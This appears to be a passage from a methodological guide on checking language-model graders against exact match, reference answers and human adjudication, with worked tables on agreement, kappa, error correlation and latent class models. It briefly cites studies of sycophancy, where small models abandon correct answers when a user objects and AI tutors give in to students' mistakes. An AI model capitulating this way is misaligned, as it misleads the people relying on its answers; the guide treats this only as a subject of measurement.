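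Most gold answers are right and seldom conflict with what a good grader has learned, so the problem arises less often in practice than in these tests. But outdated facts and errors in the key do cause conflicts, and the grader may not follow the key even when instructed to treat it as always correct, as in *TruthRL*.

### When a reference makes marks worse

Even a correct reference can mislead a grader if other answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the grader fixed and varied what its prompt contained. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks:

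| Material in the prompt | Factual questions with one answer | Sentences in news summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source text and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On the factual questions, the reference answer helped the grader more than the source text did, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. On the summaries, showing the grader a correct reference summary along with the article undid most of the article's benefit. The grader flagged 70% of correct sentences as errors, up from 31% with the article alone. This is probably because two good summaries can include different facts, so the reference may not support a true sentence.

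A similar problem affects short-answer questions when the answer key lists only some of the correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader given only the answer key to check against wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key was incomplete.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where the order of steps can vary. Models had to plan a series of calls to software tools, and six graders marked each plan with and without a reference plan. The marks treated as correct came from a program that compared the plan with the reference. Including the reference raised agreement with the program for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

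In some cases, Gemini missed flaws only when it had the reference. In one plan about a cloud-computing budget, the first call needed a trend estimate that no earlier step had produced. Gemini pointed this out without the reference, but when it had the reference it gave full marks for the order of the calls, reasoning that the two tools were independent. Verma and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to such over-reliance on the reference. They also gave Gemini reference plans from unrelated tasks, and on medium and hard requests its agreement was the same as with the right ones. This suggests that having a reference changed its marking regardless of what the reference contained.

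The averages are weaker evidence than the cases, because the prompt without a reference made full marks the default and most plans were good. Llama-3.3-70B's plans for easy requests earned 96.1% of the available marks, so a grader that gave every plan full marks would have agreed with the program about 96% of the time. Gemini agreed with the program on 95.7% of these plans without the reference and 90.5% with it. On hard requests planned by the weakest model, where a lenient grader makes more mistakes, the reference raised Gemini's agreement from 70.8% to 73.4% and GPT-5.4's from 73.3% to 76.9%.

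### Setting up the anchor run

The anchor run should give the grader the same prompt and the same kinds of input as the evaluation being checked. If that evaluation gives the grader gold answers, the anchor run should too. If it has none, the evaluator should keep the anchor run's gold answers out of the grader's prompt and use them only afterwards, to score the grader's marks. The same rule applies to source documents and rubrics.

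The wording should also stay the same. In *AgentJudgeBench*, changing the default from full marks to half marks raised average agreement on hard requests by 0.4 points for plans from Llama-3.3-70B and by 5.6 points for plans from the weakest model.

When multiple-choice questions serve as anchors for an open-ended evaluation, the evaluator should replace the answer's letter with the text of the option, because a grader without the list of options can't interpret the letter. Chen and colleagues gave their grader bare letters without the options in an early version of their test, which made it appear unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator should also leave out the other options if the final evaluation has none.

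If the gold answers are hidden, the grader's marks are only as good as its ability to solve or check the questions. To see how much this matters, the evaluator can have the grader answer the anchor questions itself, then report q1 and q0 separately for the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Questions on which the grader reaches its output limit before answering should count as wrong. Leaving them out raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.6% to 84.0%.

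Running the grader a second time with the gold answers included can also help. If it makes few mistakes with them and many without, it has trouble solving the questions. If it makes many mistakes both times, the prompt or the answer key may be at fault. The error rates from this extra run should not replace those from the run without gold answers.

If the grader is too weak, adding source material to the final evaluation may help more than switching to a stronger model. Kumar and colleagues tested three graders on whether a document supported a claim. The best grader without the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst grader with it had 0.775. The evaluator could also have a model draft reference answers and a person verify them. Either change creates a new grading task, so the evaluator has to repeat the anchor run with the new inputs.

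Even when the prompt omits the gold answer, the grader may have learned it in training if the benchmark is public. Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 62.6% on GPQA-Diamond but 54.7% on a newer set of hard questions in the same subjects. Differences between the two sets may explain part of the gap, but memorised answers would also make a grader look better on the anchor set than on new questions. Using recent or unpublished anchor questions reduces this risk.

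## Comparing the grader with exact match and settling disagreements

After the anchor run, every answer has one mark from the scoring rule and one from the grader. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and exact match accepts 600 of its answers. The grader accepts 570 of those 600, and also accepts 74 of the 400 answers that exact match rejects:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
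| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match accepts | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Exact match rejects | 74 | 326 | 400 |
| Total | 644 | 356 | 1,000 |

The marks match on 570 + 326 = 896 answers, so raw agreement is 89.6%. If exact match is always right, the grader's sensitivity is 570/600 = 0.95 and its specificity is 326/400 = 0.815. These rates are only apparent, because exact match may be wrong in some of the 104 disagreements. Using them to correct the grader's score of 64.4% would just reproduce exact match's score of 60.0%.

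### Looking for impossible counts

Counts of the grader's labels can reveal software faults before anyone reads an answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how often small models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each response as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear. The first graded run had 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear responses. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected.

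The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. The program that read the verdicts searched for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains that string, so it recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". They changed it to match whole words and to look for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could repeat the grading in minutes without spending hours generating the text again.

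In the 1,000-answer example, the same fault would move all 356 rejected answers into the "Grader accepts" column. Agreement would fall to 60%, which a poor grader could also produce. The empty "Grader rejects" column would be a much clearer sign that something is broken.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how many answers are correct. A grader that accepted everything would agree with exact match on 60% of the answers in the example, and on 95% if exact match accepted 950 of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur if the two marked independently, each accepting the same share of answers as before. Exact match accepts 60% and the grader 64.4%, so by chance they would both accept 0.6 × 0.644 = 0.386 of the answers and both reject 0.4 × 0.356 = 0.142. Expected agreement is therefore 0.529, and

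κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.896 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) = 0.78

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The grader that accepts everything gets 0 in both cases above.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders. On MT-Bench, the graders chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with those of human experts on 2,391 pairs. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every grader, including the newest models.

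Chance correction explains only part of the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench having three roughly balanced labels (either response is better, or they tie), which puts chance agreement near one third. At that level of chance agreement, however, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Their raw agreement excludes the pairs that people called ties. If their kappa includes those pairs, the two figures describe different sets of items, which could account for much of the remaining gap.

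The formula fits their results better on RewardBench, where the preferred response was equally likely to come first or second, so chance agreement is about one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels there 95.6% of the time, which should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. Subtracting 33 to 41 points from other agreement figures is therefore not a reliable rule of thumb.

Kappa also changes with the accuracy of the tested model. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, kappa between its marks and the true marks is 0.85 if 64% of the answers are correct but only 0.61 if 95% are. Kappas for models of different accuracy are therefore not directly comparable. Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. An evaluator should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

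### Settling the disagreements

Adjudication means settling disputed marks by careful review, usually by a human expert. In the example, the reviewer finds that all 30 answers accepted only by exact match are correct, so the grader was wrong to reject them. Of the 74 answers accepted only by the grader, 38 are correct answers that exact match failed to recognise and 36 are wrong. Another 2 correct answers are among the 326 that both rejected. Exact match had therefore wrongly rejected 40 correct answers, and the true counts are:

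| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 608 | 32 | 640 |
| Wrong | 36 | 324 | 360 |

True accuracy is 64.0%. The grader's specificity is 324/360 = 0.90, up from the apparent 0.815, because the grader was right to accept more than half of the answers counted as false acceptances. Its sensitivity is 608/640 = 0.95, unchanged only because it also accepted 95% (38 of 40) of the correct answers that exact match had missed. If it had rejected more of these unusually worded answers, its sensitivity would have fallen.

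The reviewer has to check disagreements in both directions, because a matching rule looser than exact match can accept wrong answers. Aamir and Bin Adil compared Claude's marks with those from a rule that accepted any response containing the right answer. A model that gives in to the user often repeats the right answer while rejecting it ("it's not Mars, it's Venus"), so the rule counted many of these responses as correct. Switching to Claude's marks changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other.

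The two marks sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested graders on answers that were supposed to follow source documents. The labels recorded whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, while the graders could flag any error. Reviewers examined 25 answers that were labeled as avoiding the false claim but that a grader had flagged. None was a clear false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. The sample is small, so the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 12%.

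A reviewer needs more options than "exact match was right" and "the grader was right". The automated checker that Berriche and colleagues ran on 998 suspect questions also had verdicts for when both answers were wrong (16 questions) and when the evidence was inconclusive (91 questions). Neither of the first two options would have fit these cases, which made up about 11% of the total. If some disputes in an anchor set remain unresolved, the evaluator can compute the error rates twice, counting those answers first as correct and then as wrong.

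It also helps to hide the existing marks from the reviewer, who might otherwise defer to the answer key when the key itself is in doubt. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a grader called JEV with GPT-6, using human reviewers who did not see the benchmark labels. Of 990 items, they examined all 163 on which at least one grader disagreed with the label. On 69 items from JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks in the set, exactly one grader matched the label. The reviewers favoured GPT-6 on 57 of these and JEV on one, so the difference between the graders was not just noise in the labels.

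### Reviewing answers that both marked the same way

If the reviewer had checked only the 104 disagreements, the 2 correct answers that both exact match and the grader rejected would have counted as wrong, and accuracy would have been 63.8% instead of 64.0%. That error is small, but it can be much larger if the grader and exact match often make the same mistake, for instance because the answer key is wrong.

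*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found many such errors in the marks of two graders that judged whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistakes. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements and a random sample of 100 cases on which the graders agreed, and they overturned 10 of the 100 agreed marks. Two language models may share more mistakes than a language model and a fixed rule do, so this figure doesn't apply to exact-match anchoring. But it shows that agreement alone is weak evidence that a mark is right.

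Reviewing every agreed answer would defeat the purpose of automatic grading, so evaluators usually review a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large to find rare errors. In the example, a reviewer who draws 100 of the 326 answers that both rejected has a 48% chance of finding neither of the two correct ones. If a random sample of 100 contains no errors, the 3/n limit for random audits still allows an error rate of up to about 3%. That would be roughly 10 correct answers among these 326, or about 17 wrong ones among the 570 that both accepted.

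The evaluator then has to weight the results, because the reviewer has seen all of the disputed answers but only some of the agreed ones. For each of the four groups, multiply the number of answers by the share of reviewed answers that turned out to be correct, then add the results. With complete review, this gives

570 × 1 + 30 × 1 + 74 × (38/74) + 326 × (2/326) = 640

If a sample of 100 from the last group contained one correct answer, that group would contribute an estimated 326 × 0.01, or about 3, correct answers. Counting only the one the reviewer found would underestimate the errors that exact match and the grader share. The same weighting works when there are so many disagreements that the evaluator has to sample them too.

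### What disagreements look like on real benchmarks

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 vision-language models and seven memory agents (systems that store and retrieve parts of earlier conversations) answer questions about long conversations with images. Qwen3-VL-235B graded the answers. The researchers then used rules to re-grade 12,234 answers from the seven question types that a program can check.

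The grader accepted an answer that the rule rejected in 5.4% of cases, and rejected one that the rule accepted in 1.0%. These figures are weighted by the number of answers of each type, and they are shares of all answers. To get the apparent false acceptance rate, the acceptances have to be divided by the number of answers that the rule rejected:

| Question type | Answers | Rule's score | Grader's score | Accepted by grader only, share of all answers | Accepted by grader only, share of answers the rule rejected | Accepted by rule only, share of all answers |
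| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 1,551 | 10.6% | 11.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Arithmetic | 1,440 | 5.5% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 1,082 | 42.2% | 47.3% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Order of events | 661 | 15.0% | 27.5% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Longer of two durations | 2,632 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Dates | 2,285 | 47.3% | 53.0% | 8.6% | 16.3% | 3.1% |
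| Unanswerable questions | 2,583 | 73.8% | 78.1% | 5.7% | 21.8% | 1.4% |
| All | 12,234 | 37.8% | 42.3% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

As a share of all answers, the grader looks most lenient on the order of events, where it gave credit for nearly correct sequences. As a share of the answers that the rule rejected, it was most lenient on unanswerable questions, where a model should say that it lacks the information. The grader accepted about 22% of the rejected answers to these questions, often because they hedged without clearly declining to answer.

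The arithmetic answers show why kappa is useful. The grader and the rule agreed on 98.5% of them, compared with 95.0% for durations. But models got almost all of the arithmetic wrong, so most of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Kappa is about 0.87 for arithmetic and 0.89 for durations.

Ren and colleagues treat the rule as correct here, so these are apparent errors, like the 74 in the example. They also had three people label 484 answers, including free-form ones that no rule can mark. Judged by the labels those people agreed on, the grader wrongly accepted 29 answers and wrongly rejected 2, which confirms that it is lenient overall.

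However, only 3 of the 29 false acceptances came from the first six question types in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute the disagreements over dates to "format-flexible date matching", so some of those answers may be correct dates in a format the rule didn't recognise. For dates in particular, adjudication would be needed to tell how much of the 16.3% is due to grader error.

The rankings of the 34 systems also depended on whether the rule or the grader marked the answers. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order. They had the same top five and shared seven of the top ten. The researchers conclude that the grader's leniency does not reorder the top of the table, but with a correlation of 0.78, systems lower down could still differ widely in rank.

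The three systems that dropped out of the top ten under the rule all wrote long justifications, which the grader accepted and the rule rejected. The grader may have been too lenient, or the rule may have failed to find correct answers in long responses, so the comparison alone can't show which ranking is more accurate.

Park and colleagues found far fewer disagreements when they checked GPT-5 on whole-number mathematics answers, and they traced most of them to the rule. Their program and GPT-5 agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 runs that the program could read (74.1% of all runs), which left 483 disagreements. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rule rejected and rejected 132 that it accepted. The researchers then separated the runs by how the program had found the answer:

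| How the program found the answer | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in a box, or the response was only the answer | 44,982 | 20 | 0.04% |
| Number taken from an answer-like phrase or the last line | 25,449 | 463 | 1.8% |

In the typical disagreement, the program had picked a number from the middle of a long calculation, while GPT-5 had read the stated final answer. GPT-5 was more lenient than the program in 351 cases and stricter in 132, but these counts are therefore little evidence that GPT-5 is a lenient grader.

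The breakdown also explains why agreement was half a percentage point lower when models reasoned before answering. The program had to search for a number in 46% of those responses, compared with 26% of the others. When the answer was clearly marked, agreement was almost identical with and without reasoning (99.96% and 99.95%), so the difference does not suggest that GPT-5 has trouble with long responses.

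Separating disagreements by extraction method takes little work and can greatly reduce the number that people need to review. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), for example, two graders re-marked 1,770 outcomes and agreed with strict string matching on 96.6% and 95.9%. Many of the disagreements came from formatting that the string matcher could not parse, such as an answer line in bold. On the 1,515 outcomes it could parse, agreement rose to 98.2% for both graders. Most of the remaining disagreements were correct answers in another form, but a few were paraphrases that a strict reader might reject.

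### Combining the two marks into one score

An evaluator who has both marks may want to combine them into a single score. In the 1,000-answer example, where true accuracy is 64.0%, the options compare as follows:

| An answer counts as correct if | Score | Score minus truth, points | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match accepts it | 60.0% | −4.0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
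| The grader accepts it | 64.4% | +0.4 | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| Either accepts it | 67.4% | +3.4 | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Both accept it | 57.0% | −7.0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Accepting an answer if either the grader or exact match accepts it leads to the fewest mistakes, so this rule is the better choice for deciding which individual answers are correct. However, it gives a much worse estimate of the model's accuracy than the grader alone. The grader makes 68 mistakes, but its 32 false rejections nearly cancel its 36 false acceptances in the overall score. The combined rule removes 30 of the false rejections and leaves all of the false acceptances, which raises the score by 3 points.

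Many evaluators run exact match first and send only the misses to the grader. They don't describe this as combining the marks, but it gives the same result as accepting an answer if either method accepts it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI agents, marks answers to two sets of search questions this way. An exact match counts as correct immediately. If there is no match but the program has extracted an answer, GPT-5.6 Luna checks it, which recovers correct answers that are worded differently from the key. This also saves money, because the example would need 400 calls to the grader instead of 1,000. But the grader can only raise the score, because it never sees an answer that exact match has accepted.

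Zhang and colleagues avoid this for mathematics by sending an answer to the grader only if the question's reference answer is a free-form description that no rule can check. Because this choice depends on the question and not on whether the model's answer failed to match, the grader's false rejections can still offset its false acceptances.

A short calculation shows when checking only the misses gives a worse score than the grader alone. Let a be the share of all answers that the grader wrongly accepts, r the share that it wrongly rejects, and m the share that are correct but rejected by both. If exact match accepts no wrong answers, the grader's score is off by a − r and the combined score by a − m. The combined score is further from the truth when

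a > (r + m) / 2

In the example, a is 3.6% and the right-hand side is 1.7%. The comparison also depends on the tested model's accuracy. With the same error rates, a model that is right 95% of the time would score 90.8% with the grader alone and 95.2% with the combination. The two designs are about equally accurate when the model's true accuracy is 79%, and the combination is less accurate below that.

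Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, shows how much the choice can matter in practice. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and Pall scored the same answers with a string-matching rule, with a small grader (phi4-mini) and with the combination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B went from last place to a tie for first:

| Scoring | Range across the 12 models | DeepSeek model's score | DeepSeek model's rank |
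| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String matching | 75.1% to 89.7% | 75.1% | 12th |
| Grader | 87.2% to 94.8% | 92.4% | 7th (tied) |
| Either accepts | 94.1% to 98.0% | 98.0% | 1st (tied) |

On the question types it reviewed, the grader accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek answers that string matching had rejected, and rejected 23 that string matching had accepted. The combination gives the model credit for all 93 and ignores the 23 rejections. Some of those rejections may have been right, because Pall's rule accepts approximate matches and can let wrong answers through. Pall includes the combination to show what happens when a grader can only add credit, and does not recommend it as a score.

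Evaluators who want to keep exact match as the first step can have a person review the answers that exact match rejects but the grader accepts. In the example, the person would review 74 answers and reject the 36 that are wrong, which gives a score of 63.8%. Only the 2 correct answers that both exact match and the grader rejected would still be marked incorrectly.

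## Adding a second grader

When a second grader marks the same answers as the first, a person can review the short list of answers on which the graders disagree. Scoring every tested model with each grader also shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of grader. But comparing the graders' marks can't reveal mistakes that both make.

### Why agreement can hide errors

Suppose two graders each mark 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and each gets 100 of them wrong. They disagree on an answer when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, they share 10 errors (10% of 10%) and each makes 90 alone. If they share 60 errors, each makes only 40 alone:

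| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by each grader | 100 | 100 |
| Errors both make | 10 | 60 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Errors left after a person settles every disagreement | 10 | 60 |

The second pair agrees more often and gives the reviewer less work, yet six times as many errors remain after the review. In general, if the graders' error rates are e1 and e2 and they share errors on a fraction s of the answers,

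disagreement rate = e1 + e2 − 2s

The evaluator can observe only the disagreement rate, which gives a lower bound on the graders' average error rate. If two graders disagree on 8% of answers, their average error rate must be at least 4%. The disagreement rate doesn't give a useful upper bound, because two poor graders that make the same mistakes would disagree as rarely as two very accurate ones. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs gold labels, or adjudication that includes some of the answers on which the graders agree.

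The table's second column uses a realistic error correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means two graders err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same average for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

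### Two graders on olympiad mathematics

Changing the grader can change which model comes first. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), Ballon, Algaba and colleagues revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, into Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician edited 647 problem statements and tagged 247 problems that didn't suit exact-answer grading, such as those asking for a proof. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems.

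Two graders then compared each response with the reference answer. One was Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose. The other was GPT-5 mini. The last three columns give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points:

| Tested model | GPT-5 mini's score | Omni-Judge's score | Gap, all problems | Gap, easiest quarter | Gap, hardest quarter |
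| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% | 83.43% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% | 86.99% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% | 83.47% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95% | 77.45% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% | 74.93% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by three points when GPT-5 mini grades, but comes third when Omni-Judge does. Ballon and colleagues conclude that the graders disagree more as problems get harder. The gaps for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude do grow steadily with difficulty.

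GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the gap between its two scores. Its gaps on the easiest and hardest problems are the same size with opposite signs, so they can't show whether disagreement grew. Over all the problems, its two scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, but the graders disagreed on 338 answers (8.1%), so comparing only the scores would miss most of the disagreement. GPT-5 mini alone must have accepted about 191 of the 338, and Omni-Judge alone about 147.

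Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of those 338 disagreements. They traced 14 to the dataset, where 11 reference answers were wrong or incomplete and 3 problems were badly posed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 where the reference was 1/2 + √93/6. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge mismarked about 270 of GPT-5's answers, or 6.5%. It still gave GPT-5 a score close to the one GPT-5 mini gave, because it wrongly accepted some answers and wrongly rejected others.

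The review also found mistakes in the answer key that the graders handled differently. One problem asks for every pair of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family that includes the pair (9, 2). GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat the reference as correct, so it rejected the answer. Omni-Judge accepted the answer but gave incorrect reasoning.

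The 96.4% doesn't measure GPT-5 mini's accuracy, because the mathematicians reviewed only answers from GPT-5, which belongs to the same model family, and only those on which the two graders disagreed. They didn't look for errors among the 3,843 answers that both graders marked the same way.

Such shared errors occurred on the tagged problems. Sixty-one of these problems originally came with an image. On 28 of the 61, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and the researchers confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On estimation problems, the two graders agreed 88% of the time, but both often rejected estimates that would have earned a high score under the contest's rules.

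### Choosing graders from different families

An evaluator can try to prevent shared errors by choosing which model grades which answers. In their study of Arabic Wikipedia facts, Aijaz and colleagues used graders to check the string matching and followed two rules to keep the graders independent. GLM-5.2, which had written the questions and gold answers, never graded. No grader marked answers from its own model family, so Qwen3.6-35B graded the Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss models, and gpt-oss-120B graded Qwen.

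They sampled 1,080 answers from each set of results, with equal numbers for each language and for facts the model knew well, knew weakly or didn't know. They then weighted the results to match the full set, in which most facts were unknown:

| Tested model | Grader | Only string matching accepts | Only the grader accepts | Estimated error of string matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
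| Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.6-35B | 1.3% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.6-35B | 2.8% | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | gpt-oss-120B | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |

Both graders marked a shared subset of the Llama and Gemma answers and agreed on 94.5% to 95.9% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.89 to 0.92. Switching graders changed the estimated error for these two models by less than one point. The gpt-oss and Qwen answers, which had the highest estimated error, each had only one eligible grader under the own-family rule.

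High agreement between the graders doesn't show how often both were wrong. The audit of 1,500 gold answers partly addresses this, although a model carried it out too. Qwen3.6-35B compared each gold answer with the sentence it came from and found no contradictions, but in 12.1% of cases the sentence didn't settle the question. Checking against a text makes the audit depend less on what the model remembers, which matters because models from different families lack much of the same knowledge. In the same study, of the facts unknown to at least one model in a pair from different families, 75% to 91% were unknown to both, partly because most facts in the set were unknown to every model. Graders without gold answers would often have to guess about the same questions.

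Choosing a second grader from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one (a model anyone can download), it was 0.07. A low correlation is useful in a second grader, but small models make many more errors, and a person has to review the resulting disagreements.

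Suppose the first grader is wrong on 8% of 1,000 items, which is about the average for the GPT, Claude and Grok models. Combining the average error rates and correlations gives a rough comparison:

| Second grader | Its error rate | Error correlation with the first | Disagreements to review | First grader's errors found, of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | about 65 | about 32 |
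| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | about 350 | about 44 |

The small model exposes 12 more of the first grader's errors than another leading model does, but a person has to review about five times as many items. The leading model is the better choice if review time is scarce. If finding hidden errors matters more, the evaluator could also run the small model on a random sample.

### Two graders with different questions

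A second grader can also apply a different standard. In the traffic-sign study by Noe and colleagues, the 0–10 quality scores and the strict equivalence marks correlated at 0.644 across 4,680 evaluations. A correlation between a graded score and a yes/no mark can't reach 1 unless the scores take only two values, so this figure is not directly comparable with the correlation between two 0–10 graders.

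The main kind of disagreement, a good quality score with a failed equivalence test, occurred in 8.0% of evaluations. The rate varied with how much of the sign was visible and peaked at 14.2% when most of it was showing, perhaps because the AI systems then wrote good descriptions that missed a detail. The disagreement formula doesn't apply to these rates because the two graders measure different things, but the rates are still useful when a rule has legal force.

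The researchers also compared the graders with human ratings on 49 descriptions. They reported a correlation of 0.81 between the human ratings and the 0–10 grader, but with so few descriptions the true value could plausibly be from about 0.69 to 0.89. The correlation supports the quality scores, but people would also have to give yes/no marks to measure the strict grader's errors.

### Asking the same grader again

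Running one grader several times is easier than finding a second one, and it averages out random variation in the marks, but it can't remove a mistake the grader makes every time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models mark 250 responses from VerifyBench under three prompts. Each model marked each response ten times per prompt, with the randomness setting high enough for its verdicts to vary. This gave 52,500 judgments to compare with human labels.

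Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings of the same response, measured separately among correct and wrong responses. N ratings then carry as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half of the responses are correct, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further ratings would add very little. For the model and prompt with the lowest correlation, twenty ratings would be worth 1.89, and no number of ratings could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.99.

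An evaluator who treats the ten ratings as independent will therefore underestimate the standard error, by a factor of about 2.7 at the median correlation in the study.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Repeated ratings look attractive partly because a statistical method can, under the right conditions, turn them into error rates without any gold labels. This method, the latent class model, treats each answer's true status as an unknown with two possible values, correct or wrong. If the ratings are independent, a correct answer gets each acceptance with probability q1 (the grader's sensitivity), and a wrong one with probability 1 − q0 (its false acceptance rate). If θ is the share of answers that are correct, the probability that an answer gets k acceptances in N ratings is

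P(k) = θ·Bin(k; N, q1) + (1 − θ)·Bin(k; N, 1 − q0)

where Bin(k; N, q) is the chance of k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

With q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.8 and ten ratings per answer, the grader accepts most correct answers about nine times and most wrong ones about twice. A chart of these counts has two humps, whose positions give q1 and q0 and whose relative sizes give θ. The method needs at least three ratings per answer. It also assumes that the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, because otherwise we couldn't tell which hump belongs to the correct answers.

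The same idea works with several different graders, each with its own error rates, but two are not enough. Two graders give five unknowns (θ and two error rates for each grader), but the four possible combinations of marks provide only three independent numbers.

The method fails when ratings are correlated. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader with the same q1 and q0 gives each answer the same mark all ten times. It accepts 540 correct answers and 80 wrong ones every time, and rejects the other 380 every time. Fitting the model to these data would indicate a perfect grader and a true accuracy of 62%, because the grader repeats each of its 140 errors all ten times.

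Real graders came close to this. Zhang and Martinez fitted the model in 42 settings, one for each combination of seven graders, three prompts and two parts of the benchmark. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points.

The proposed fix is a beta-binomial model, which gives each answer its own probability of acceptance and estimates ρ along with the error rates. It generally needs at least five ratings per answer. On the balanced part, its 95% intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 90% of settings, but they were 53 points wide on average, compared with 4 for the simpler model. In simulations with ten ratings and a ρ of 0.9, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the sum of the error rates by 19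 points when the true sum was 25.

Labelling a few answers can help more than using a better model. In three settings where the graders barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, labelling 5% of the answers (five to seven) cut the average error in the estimated accuracy from 29 points to 3. The labelled answers were chosen to have almost the same share of correct ones as the full sample, so a random selection would usually do worse.

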